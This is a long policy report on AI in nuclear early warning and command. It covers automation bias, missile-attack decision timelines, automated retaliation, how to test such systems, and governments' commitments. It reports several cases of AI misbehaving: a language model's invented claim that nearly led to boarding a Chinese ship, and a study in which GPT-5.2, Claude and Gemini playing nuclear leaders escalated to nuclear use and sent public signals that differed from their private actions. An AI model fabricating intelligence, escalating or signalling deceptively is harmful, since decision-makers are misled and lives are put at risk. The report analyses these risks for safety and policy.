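One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", though a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic dispute. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The public account does not explain why the officials took a second look. If a routine procedure required it, the system worked, though only just, but if somebody happened to be suspicious, the next error might go unnoticed. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened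 before and the military had no standard guidelines for catching them.

Even a low rate of invention can produce many false claims. Suppose an agency produces 100 reports a day, each containing 40 factual claims, and a language model invents one claim in 200. The reports would contain about 20 false claims a day, and reviewers who caught 90% of them would still miss two. Most of the missed claims would be harmless, but nobody could know in advance which one would lead a military to launch aircraft.

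### Checking what the software leaves out

The officials could check the claim about the ship because it was in front of them. Noticing something that software has left out is much harder. This difficulty matters most for the commanders' case for AI, which is largely that there is too much data for people to read.

In the earlier example, examining 10,000 satellite images a day at five minutes each took about 104 people. If a model picks out the 500 most interesting images, five people can examine them, and they will notice when the model has mistaken a fishing boat for a submarine. But they will miss a submarine in one of the other 9,500 images, because nobody looks at those. Checking them too would take 99 more people, which is all the labour the AI was supposed to save.

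A partial check would need only one extra analyst, who could examine 96 randomly chosen rejected images each day. If the model wrongly rejected ten important images a day, the analyst would find about one every ten days, or 37 a year. That is enough for a good estimate of the model's error rate, which engineers could use to improve the model. But any particular missed image would have only a 1% chance of being found that day, so the check would be little help if that image showed preparations for an attack.

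Analysts could do better by concentrating on images the model nearly selected. This would catch borderline mistakes but miss those the model made confidently, so analysts would also need to check some images at random. It is similarly hard to find what a language model has left out of a summary. A reader can look up each claim, but can find an omission only by reading the original reports.

Conventional filters create this problem too, but engineers can work out from a filter's rules what it will discard, which they cannot do with a learned model.

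Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that systems that relieve people of excess data also encourage them to hand over too much judgment. The people who remain may also lose practice. An analyst who sees only the images a model selects learns little about what an ordinary day looks like, and may find it harder to recognise an unusual one.

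Important information can also get lost after a person has found it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes the investigation of an American missile strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children in February 2026. An analyst had written a note identifying the building as a school, but the people choosing targets missed it. The investigators also found that the military's systems did not share data with each other. These findings show that having a knowledgeable person somewhere in the process is not enough, especially when the military is selecting targets by the thousand. They do not establish that AI caused the strike, and better-connected software might have brought the note to someone's attention.

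### How to make the checks better

Training is the most popular remedy, and the West Point results are encouraging. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, background in AI and skill in the practice rounds. But the academy selects its students carefully, and the researchers could not separate the effects of selection and training. The public also took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

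A short course could even be harmful. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI were more easily swayed than people with almost none. Their study compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course, so it only suggests a risk. Practising with a simulator that sometimes gives wrong answers would probably teach crews more than a lecture on automation bias. The simulator would have to be separate from live systems, because in 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays.

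Designers can also have the software display its uncertainty. The cadets switched almost twice as often when they believed their adviser had been extensively tested, while the two descriptions made little difference to the young people in the public group. Officers with the right training may therefore make better use of information about reliability. However, the descriptions covered the adviser as a whole, not its certainty about a particular aircraft.

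A percentage for each warning would be more useful, but only if it was accurate. Warnings given 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. Engineers can check this for ordinary launches, which happen every month, but not for a large nuclear attack. Petrov was right to ignore a false warning that his computer had given its highest reliability rating.

Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged people to think more carefully about the AI's recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite other research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. They report that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Most of this research studies tasks very different from nuclear warning. The experiments listed in *Hallucinations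 in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) involve tasks such as answering trivia questions, solving mazes and choosing food.

The historical evidence is strongest for access to the original data. Officers used it to expose the false attack of 1979, and officials used it to discover the error about the Chinese ship. But the data helps only if people can understand it quickly. A crew could use a separate display of radar tracks, but not a trillion pixel readings. Even when people can understand the data, they may not use it well. In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiment, everyone could see the wings and tail, yet the public still followed wrong advice about 18% of the time.

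In written reports, each claim could link to its source document. Ordinary software can confirm that the document exists, which would expose invented citations, but a person would still have to read it to see whether it supports the claim. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments used in developing nuclear options. Such a label on the report about the Chinese ship might have prompted someone to check the manifest sooner, though labels would become less useful if nearly every report carried one.

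The remaining proposal is for a second team to reach its own conclusion. If each team misses 20% of the machine's errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. That figure could be close to 20% if the second team starts by reading the first team's report or asks the same chatbot. There seems to be no published trial of second teams in nuclear warning, but the study of hard questions offers some indirect support. Participants who worked on parts of a problem without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same tendency to follow the AI when it was wrong.

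A second team should therefore work from the original data and record its judgment before it sees the AI's. Commanders would also have to decide in advance what happens when the teams disagree. If either team could stop a warning, the military would act on fewer false alarms but might miss more real attacks. This is the most expensive remedy because it requires people with the time and skill to do the work without the machine. It is practical for a handful of serious warnings a month, but not for everything an intelligence agency collects.

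## Does faster analysis give leaders more time to decide?

AI could give an American president a few more minutes to respond to a land-based missile attack, but it could do very little in an attack by a nearby submarine. The president would benefit from the extra minutes only if commanders left them for deciding. Commanders might instead ask for a decision sooner, and rivals who feel threatened might put their own forces on higher alert.

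### A minute-by-minute budget

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline of an American response to a Russian missile attack. Blair, a former launch officer, campaigned against keeping missiles ready for quick launch. The first column of times below is his. The second is hypothetical and applies the same steps to a missile fired from a submarine about 2,000 kilometres away, which would arrive in roughly 12 minutes.

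| Step | Land-based missile, minutes after launch | Submarine missile, minutes after launch | What could shorten the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0–1 | 0–1 | Very little |
| Crews assess the warning | 1–4 | 1–4 | AI or conventional software |
| Officers reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | 4–9 | Simpler procedures, better communications |
| STRATCOM's commander briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 | Clearer summaries |
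| The president deliberates | 10–17 | 10–12 | – |
| The president gives the order and the Pentagon sends it | 17–20 | Too late | Conventional software |
| Crews check the order and prepare the missiles | 20–22 | Too late | Fewer checks |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | Too late | Nothing |
| Enemy warheads begin to land | 27–30 | 12 | – |

The last American missiles have to launch by minute 27, and the steps between the president's decision and that launch take ten minutes, so the president has to decide by minute 17.

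Blair gives the president seven minutes to deliberate, which fits the usual estimate of less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows only two or three minutes at best. The estimates may differ because of how much checking the president waits for. In Blair's timeline, ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is deliberating. A president who waited for the radars to finish would have two minutes left to decide.

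NTI's estimate of 18 to 28 minutes is much longer because it covers warning, briefing and decision together. NTI starts with a flight time of about half an hour and subtracts only the launch process, which takes two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarines.

### An attack from a nearby submarine

In the submarine example, the warhead lands two minutes after the briefing ends. To launch the silo missiles before it hit, the president would have had to give the order by minute two. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a 1975 RAND report found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. That shorter launch time would move the deadline only to minute five, when officers would still be trying to reach the president.

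AI could not close this gap. If crews assessed the warning instantly, the briefing would end at minute seven, still too late by either estimate. If the conference call also took no time, the briefing would end at minute two, which by Blair's figures would leave no time for thought.

Public timelines for this kind of attack are scarce. Defense and Freedom's *A doomsday timeline* (2017), a blog post that copies a Cold War timeline from a book, describes an attack by hundreds of land-based missiles and a few from a submarine off the coast. The timeline allows five minutes for both the decision and the order. This is weak evidence, but it supports the same conclusion.

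The problem is old. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, also in the National Security Archive's collection, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to submarine strikes on missile silos. Blair adds that speed would not help against stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast, because they would probably escape detection until they hit, leaving software no warning to analyse.

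### Which minutes AI could return

In the land-based case, AI could most obviously shorten the crews' three-minute assessment. If it cut this to one minute, the president would have nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

Even this saving is hard to achieve, because software cannot calculate where a warhead will land until the missile's engines stop, and a Russian missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes. Crews already have to report their confidence at minute four. Reporting at minute two would mean judging the attack while the missiles were still accelerating, on less evidence than crews have now. The number of missiles might make a massive attack obvious, but crews would then probably not need AI to recognise it.

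The five minutes spent reaching the president offer more room to save time, but the delay has little to do with analysis. Blair writes that the Pentagon's command centre may first seek the defense secretary's approval to notify the president. STRATCOM's commander might skip the formal conference and call the president's mobile phone. Advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. An extra two minutes might therefore be more useful for getting the secretary of state on the line than for giving the president longer to think alone.

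The timing of the saved minutes also matters. Faster analysis would let the president start deliberating at minute eight, but the radars would still report between minutes 10 and 15, because software cannot make a missile rise above the horizon sooner. The president would get two more minutes with satellite data alone and no more time after the radars had confirmed the attack. Sending the order two minutes faster would move the deadline from minute 17 to minute 19, giving the president four minutes after full confirmation instead of two. The order is so short that formatting it does not need AI.

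Cutting the crews' checks would save time at the same point but would be riskier. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

### Who gets the saved time

Military officers call the time and freedom a leader has to choose a response "decision space". Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Cotton as saying that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities". That promise rests partly on the hope that faster analysis will create more decision space.

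Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains the reasoning behind this hope. If software recognised a launch sooner, leaders would regain some of the time lost to faster missiles. They could then rely less on quick, intuitive judgement and more on slow, deliberate reasoning, a distinction Horowitz takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They would also feel less pressure to launch in response to a false warning.

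The reasoning is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether leaders decide better with nine minutes than with seven. There is also no public measurement of how much time AI saves in any step of the American process. Such a measurement may be slow to appear, because *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI a low priority for now. It is concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though it is still working on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command.

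The main objection is that the military may use the saved minutes to act sooner. Suppose crews finish their assessment at minute two and the briefing ends at minute eight. If the deadline stays at minute 17, the president gains two minutes to decide. But planners might prefer an order by minute 15, so that every missile is sure to be launched before the first warhead lands. The president would then have seven minutes again, and would have to decide just as the last radar data arrived.

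Faster reporting could also bring more false alarms to the president. In 1979 NORAD took eight minutes to declare that an apparent attack was not real. In Blair's timeline, the president's briefing starts eight minutes after the first sensor data. If crews had passed the warning up two minutes sooner without speeding up their checks, the president would have been hearing about options for retaliation before NORAD had finished checking. AI that exposed errors sooner would have the opposite effect. The time saved is therefore most likely to help if it is used to reject false warnings and the rules for bringing in the president stay the same.

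Rivals can also cancel out the time AI saves. If AI saves two minutes and an enemy then moves its submarines close enough to cut missile flight time by five, the president has three minutes less to decide than before. An enemy's own AI could also speed up its missile targeting, as Correll warned, though it would not make the missiles fly faster.

Horowitz is also concerned about the speed of conventional war. A government that expected AI to help an enemy defeat its armies or kill its leaders within hours might adopt launch on warning, or authorise lower-ranking commanders in advance to fire nuclear weapons (pre-delegation). But he gives reasons to doubt this. Nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war is going badly and that time is short, and leaders generally dislike giving up control over escalation. He writes that researchers lack the evidence to settle the question because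 militaries have barely begun to put AI into nuclear systems.

He predicts that the outcome will depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government confident in its second strike has little reason to take risks with AI to save a few minutes, but one that doubts its ability to retaliate may feel forced to take them.

### How better tracking could put a rival on alert

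AI could itself create those doubts. China and Russia protect some of their missiles by moving them around on large trucks, and every major nuclear power hides missiles in submarines. Horowitz describes how drones could watch the trucks for long periods while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence, almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. Task Force Ocean, an American naval research project, tried to collect data on the oceans and train software to track submarines better than people can.

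Finding a mobile launcher is still much easier than destroying it. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and an attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the drone saw it. If each warhead destroys everything within three kilometres, covering that circle would take about 44 warheads. If the missile arrived in ten minutes, it would take about five warheads. Updating the missile's target in flight would reduce the number further, but only if the tracking never failed.

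The attacker would also have to find nearly every launcher at once. If a country had 100 launchers and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, five would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be under 1%. Horowitz thinks such odds would make most attackers hesitate. He is also sceptical about tracking submarines, because small underwater drones have limited power and radio signals travel badly through seawater. Watching even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors, better batteries and better AI.

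But the country that owns the launchers cannot see the attacker's software and may assume the worst. The Tsinghua University researchers who worried about American tracking technology in 2018 had this kind of fear. A worried government could send its launchers out of their bases, keep more warheads on its missiles, or prepare to launch on warning. American analysts might read these steps as preparations for an attack. If tracking improved alongside Golden Dome, a rival might also suspect the United States of planning to strike first and shoot down whatever missiles survived.

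American AI could therefore leave leaders in Beijing or Moscow with less time to decide, while giving the president more. Americans would be worse off too, since a Russian or Chinese false alarm could lead to an attack on the United States.

### Automated retaliation and Perimeter

The most extreme response to the shortage of time is to stop relying on a leader's decision after an attack begins. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", a call they have since repeated. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise their reasoning in *Out of the Loop*. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might destroy American command systems before anyone could order retaliation.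 An enemy who knew retaliation was automatic would have less to gain from such a strike.

Their model was a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but most describe something like this:

1. Someone turned the system on, probably in a crisis.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
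3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it got no answer, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
5. Rockets carrying radio transmitters then broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

On this account, Perimeter was only partly automatic, since an officer remained in the bunker. It responded to explosions, not to warnings of an attack, so the false alarm that Petrov dealt with in 1983 could not have set it off. Perimeter could even have given Soviet leaders more time, since they could wait out a doubtful warning knowing that their forces would retaliate if it was real.

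A system that fired on warning would have the opposite effect, because every false alarm that got past the software could start a war. The more cautious design has little need for AI, since conventional instruments can detect a nuclear explosion and checking a communications link is simple.

The United States has other ways to ensure that someone can order retaliation, including its flying command post and its submarines. The guests on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argue that the United States does not need an automated chain of nuclear command but that Russia does.

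### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation might also appeal to an aggressor. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country is often hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who handed the decision to a machine would find it harder to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored this warning. In the third, he added that AI would launch the weapon automatically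 if Russia's early warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

The two public samples read the first version and then one of the others. The members of Parliament (MPs) read all three. This table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin controlled himself:

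| Participants | Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to defy the threat | Fear of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
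| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference: 39.1% against 38.5% | About 9 points lower | No significant difference: 28.2% against 26.3% |

In the first experiment, the researchers told people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the later two, which may explain why the effect on defiance was weaker in the second. Oddly, automation made MPs less willing to defy Russia without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought that a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down.

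A nine-point change among 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. The scenario also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real aggressor would struggle to prove this, and might be bluffing. Among the first public sample, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat, whether or not it involved automation.

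Still, the experiments suggest a reason for automating that is unrelated to slow analysis. An aggressor would give up decision time deliberately, because having no chance to reconsider makes the threat frightening. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts this offensive use with Perimeter, whose purpose was defensive. The paper's scenario also uses early warning data as the trigger, so a single false detection could launch a nuclear weapon. The paper calls such systems incredibly dangerous and doesn't recommend them.

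### Language models playing leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a much-publicised study from February 2026, Payne (2026) had the large language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that model knew about the change.

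At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. These are the shares of each model's games in which it reached three levels of escalation:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times the program's accidents had escalated a lesser nuclear action to that level. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

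Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of those without one. If its six wins had been distributed at random across the 12 games, the chance of all six being in games with a deadline would have been about 3%. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

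A deadline in the game was a final turn after which the losing side could not recover. It did not give the models less time to think on each turn, so the result is weak evidence about leaders under time pressure. A president facing incoming missiles has too few minutes to absorb the information.

The games provide even less evidence about AI in early warning. The models received written descriptions of a crisis and had to outwit an opponent, whereas software that processes infrared images doesn't have to bluff anyone or win territory.

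The results are more relevant to proposals like Peters's, in which a model would advise commanders on how an enemy might react to a strike, but Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison. He cites an earlier study that found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne calls his own scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats.

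### Giving up launch under attack

AI might save two or three minutes, but a president who did not plan to launch under attack could take hours to decide. The deadline at minute 17 exists only because the silo missiles have to launch before enemy warheads land. Without that requirement, the president could wait to see whether anything exploded, which would expose any false alarm.

In Blair's timeline, much of the American response would come late anyway. The first submarine missiles would leave 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads had already begun to land. Bombers based in the United States would start attacking after eight to 12 hours. Giving up launch under attack would therefore put the silo missiles at risk, but the United States could still retaliate with its submarines.

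Critics, including some inside the government, have made this case for decades. The National Security Archive's documents include a critique from the Carter administration, but the Carter and Reagan administrations still wrote launch under attack into official nuclear policy. An early version of *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that the resulting system "is not designed to debate the decision."

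Correll opposes lowering the alert level of the silo missiles. He called the current level "critical" in written answers published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. The missiles are the most responsive part of the American arsenal. Because they are spread over a wide area, an enemy would have to launch a full-scale attack on the American homeland to destroy them, and Correll believes this deters smaller attacks.

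Part of this argument would still hold if the policy changed, because an enemy would have to aim at every silo whether or not the president planned to launch the missiles before they were hit. But an enemy who was sure the missiles would not be launched first could expect to destroy most of them, and might find an attack more attractive. How much this matters depends on whether the submarines alone would be enough to deter an attack.

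The United States could also keep the missiles on alert but plan not to fire them on warning alone. A frightened president could still order such a launch. Physical changes that made the missiles slower to launch would be more reliable, but in a crisis each side might rush to reverse them before the other did. NTI's researchers suggest judging such proposals by how much decision time they give the president, which would allow them to be compared with faster software.

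Waiting works only if someone can still order retaliation afterwards. An attack could kill the president or cut the links to the submarines, so waiting would depend on protected successors, airborne command posts and communications that survive nuclear explosions. Russia and China would also need enough of their missiles to survive a first strike, and better American tracking would make them less confident of that.

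## Can AI for warning and command be tested and limited well enough to trust?

Engineers usually learn how reliable software is by using it and counting its mistakes. A false warning serious enough to reach the president is too rare and too dangerous for that approach, so testers would need decades of results to show that a new system seldom produces one. Governments can make the problem easier by limiting what the software may do. Most of the limits they have promised so far concern the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which almost nobody proposes to use AI.

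### Thirty years without a failure

Suppose a warning system has serious failures at random, at a steady average rate of r a year. Its chance of getting through T years without one is e^(-rT), where e is about 2.718. A system that fails once a decade on average has a 37% chance of getting through ten years and a 5% chance of getting through thirty. If testers run a system for 30 years and see no failures, they can therefore be 95% confident that it fails less than once a decade on average. In general, after T years without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/T a year.

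| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Years needed with no failures | Years needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure a year | 3 | 5 |
| Less than one failure a decade | 30 | 47 |
| Less than one failure a century | 300 | 474 |

A good system could fail the test through bad luck. One that fails on average once a century would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 years.

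Handling a lot of data does not shorten the wait. The Space Force crews mentioned earlier tracked about 6,500 potential missile events a month, or 78,000 a year. If new software handled a year of these events without a serious error, testers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 3 in 78,000, which still allows about three serious errors a year.

Testers would also learn little more from running ten copies for three years than from running one. If all ten received data from the same satellites, they would make the same mistakes at the same time.

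Conditions during the test years also have to resemble the ones that matter. If dangerous crises take up 1% of the time, 30 years include less than four months of crisis. If the system had no failures in those months, that would show only that it fails fewer than ten times per year of crisis.

The existing system never had to meet this standard, so it may seem unfair. Over 18 months in 1979 and 1980, four alarms led to threat assessment conferences. A replacement then could have shown that it was probably better by running for little more than a year without such an alarm. But the military does not publish the current rate of serious false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell how good a replacement would have to be today.

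Besides evidence from years of use, engineers sometimes have proof that rule-based software will never produce a certain output from a certain input. They have no comparable method of proof for a large learned model, so they depend more heavily on tests.

### Simulation, replay and shadow running

Simulation is the quickest kind of test. A computer can simulate millions of attacks, false alarms and equipment failures in a few days, including events that have never happened. If software handles three million cases without an error, its error rate in the simulation is probably below one in a million.

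The real error rate could be much higher. Suppose the simulation leaves out conditions found in 1% of real cases, and the software fails half the time in those conditions. Its real error rate would be one in 200, which is 5,000 times the limit the simulation seemed to establish. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis. He considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient.

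Replay means feeding the software recordings from real sensors. The recordings contain real clouds, sunlight and launches, and a computer can process years of them quickly. But the current infrared satellites have been in orbit only since 2011. Even if the military kept all 15 years of data and the software handled it without a serious error, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one failure every five years. If developers needed the first ten years to train the model, only five would be left for testing, and the limit would rise to one failure every 20 months.

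An archive of sensor data also leaves out faults that occur after the data leaves the sensors, such as the chip failure of 1980. Old recordings also can't show what the new satellites in low orbit will detect.

Shadow running avoids some of these problems. The new software receives live data alongside the old system, but it has no authority and the warning crew does not see its results. A separate team compares the two systems' results and investigates whenever they disagree. This is a safe way to learn how the software performs with new sensors and in unexpected weather.

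The main drawback is that shadow running takes place in real time, so after two years the upper limit would still be 1.5 serious failures a year. The team would also miss any error that both systems made, since it would see no disagreement. And because the crew never acts on the software's results, shadow running cannot show whether people would trust the software too much. Testing for that would require exercises in which crews use the software and testers deliberately introduce errors.

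### When the software changes

This evidence applies only to the version tested. If developers retrain a model every year, no version will have more than a year of live results, so the upper limit on its failure rate will never fall below three failures a year.

Conventional software has a milder form of the same problem. A programmer who changes how a screen displays the time can usually show that the change does not affect the calculation of a missile's path. Retraining an AI model, however, can alter millions of its parameters at once, so learning to recognise a new glider may make it worse at recognising an old missile.

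Engineers can still use some of the evidence gathered on the old version if they run the old and new versions on the same archive and examine every case in which they differ. If the versions agree on all but 50 of a million recorded events, people can study those 50. The comparison covers only events in the archive, so the new version should also run in shadow mode for a time while the old one remains in use.

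The military could update the software less often, but a 30-year test would still outlast several generations of the low-orbit satellites that supply the software's data. Fewer updates would also leave the software less able to recognize new missiles and more exposed to newly discovered security flaws.

### Errors that people can undo

These difficulties matter much less when people can catch and correct an error before it does serious harm. In February 2026 more than 60 specialists in nuclear weapons, national security and AI met in Washington to discuss the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they identified eight uses of AI in nuclear forces and thought the risks varied greatly between them. They considered research one of the safer uses but thought decision support could present extreme risks.

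The table below uses their categories but separates missile warning from other monitoring. The harms and times are rough judgements.

| Use | What an error could do | Time to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on warheads | Mislead designers | Months or years |
| Maintenance | Leave a worn part in a radar | Days, if a backup works |
| Logistics and training | Send people or parts to the wrong place | Days or weeks |
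| Intelligence analysis | Suggest that an enemy is preparing to attack | Hours or days |
| War planning | Put a false assumption into a strike option | Months in peacetime, minutes in a crisis |
| Missile warning | Report a false attack or miss a real one | Minutes |
| Advice to the president | Make a mistaken strike look sensible | Minutes |
| Routing messages | Delay or lose an order | Minutes or none |
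| Directing forces | Launch a weapon without a valid order | None after launch |

Ordinary testing works well for the uses near the top, where engineers can tolerate errors. If a maintenance model makes one bad prediction a week, they can measure its error rate within months and improve it. For the uses near the bottom, even a single error could be unacceptable.

A small change in design can move a use up or down the table. For instance, an error in the Space Force's track-sorting software would be easier to undo if the software marked doubtful tracks instead of removing them. Planners have months to find mistakes in a war plan that a language model drafts in peacetime, but the same model could be dangerous if it revised the plan during an attack.

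The way a model is used can change without anyone deciding to change it. A maintenance model might predict which missiles will be working next month. If planners began using its predictions to choose missiles for a target, the model would influence a war plan, though nobody had tested it for that. The Federation of American Scientists calls this "function creep" and recommends preventing it while giving priority to lower-risk uses. Officials could prevent it by approving each use separately, instead of approving a model once for all uses.

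### What the main proposals require

In an earlier memo on risk assessment, the Federation of American Scientists concentrates on testing each system. It suggests measuring how often a model invents content and observing how it works with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers would also simulate attacks on the software and its operators. The Pentagon's chief AI office would lead the assessments with STRATCOM. That office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for American nuclear weapons.

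Testing tired operators is an improvement on testing software alone, given the evidence on automation bias. But the memo sets no pass mark, so officials could run every test, find serious weaknesses and install the software anyway. A pass mark of less than one serious failure a decade would force them to wait for the evidence or give the software a smaller role.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls on every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new generation of fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. It describes these as "comprehensive, independent periodic reviews" meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons as unlikely as possible. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately,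 but the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that these assumptions may no longer hold.

A review of this kind could find dangers that tests of single programs would miss. Reviewers who followed information from one office to the next could discover, for example, that a chatbot's summaries were reaching nuclear planners. But they would produce a judgement about weak points, not a failure rate, and their findings would soon go out of date. If the military held a review every five years and updated its software four times a year, the software would change 20 times between reviews.

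In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at SIPRI look mainly at what governments could do together. Their options include banning autonomous nuclear weapons, setting up hotlines for incidents involving AI, and publishing statements on how governments use it. The ban might have to cover any vehicle that can carry nuclear weapons, or a government could evade it by calling a nuclear-capable drone conventional. Domestic regulators could also set stricter standards for riskier uses, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian products.

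Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a commitment that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. This makes obvious sense for a drone, but switching off the software in a warning centre could leave the crew blind unless the military kept the old system running and the crew practised using it. A shutdown rule for warning systems would therefore need to cover the backup as well.

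### What governments have promised

All the main international promises are political, which means that no court or inspector can enforce them. Their wording differs in ways that matter.

| Commitment | Wording | Legal force | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Political pledge | Washington repeated its own commitment in May 2026 |
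| Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 16, 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement | China's 2025 white paper was vaguer |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a law | – |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 1, 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Not binding | The Assembly put the subject on its 2026 agenda |

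The American, British and French paper covers both warning and launch, but Shanahan points out that it does not mention AI. The Biden–Xi statement addresses AI only in the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls the statement nonbinding and describes the wider consensus as an agreement in principle rather than in practice.

The American law is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it protects human action in the "execution" of the president's decisions but does not cover the information behind them. It is also a statement of policy, which does less than a prohibition. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to ban the use of federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". The ban would have been legally binding, but the bill did not pass, and it would not have applied to warning centres.

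The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes furthest, demanding human control over whole command systems, including those that use AI. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed countries to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they put the policies into practice. It asked them to inform international forums voluntarily, as far as national security allows.

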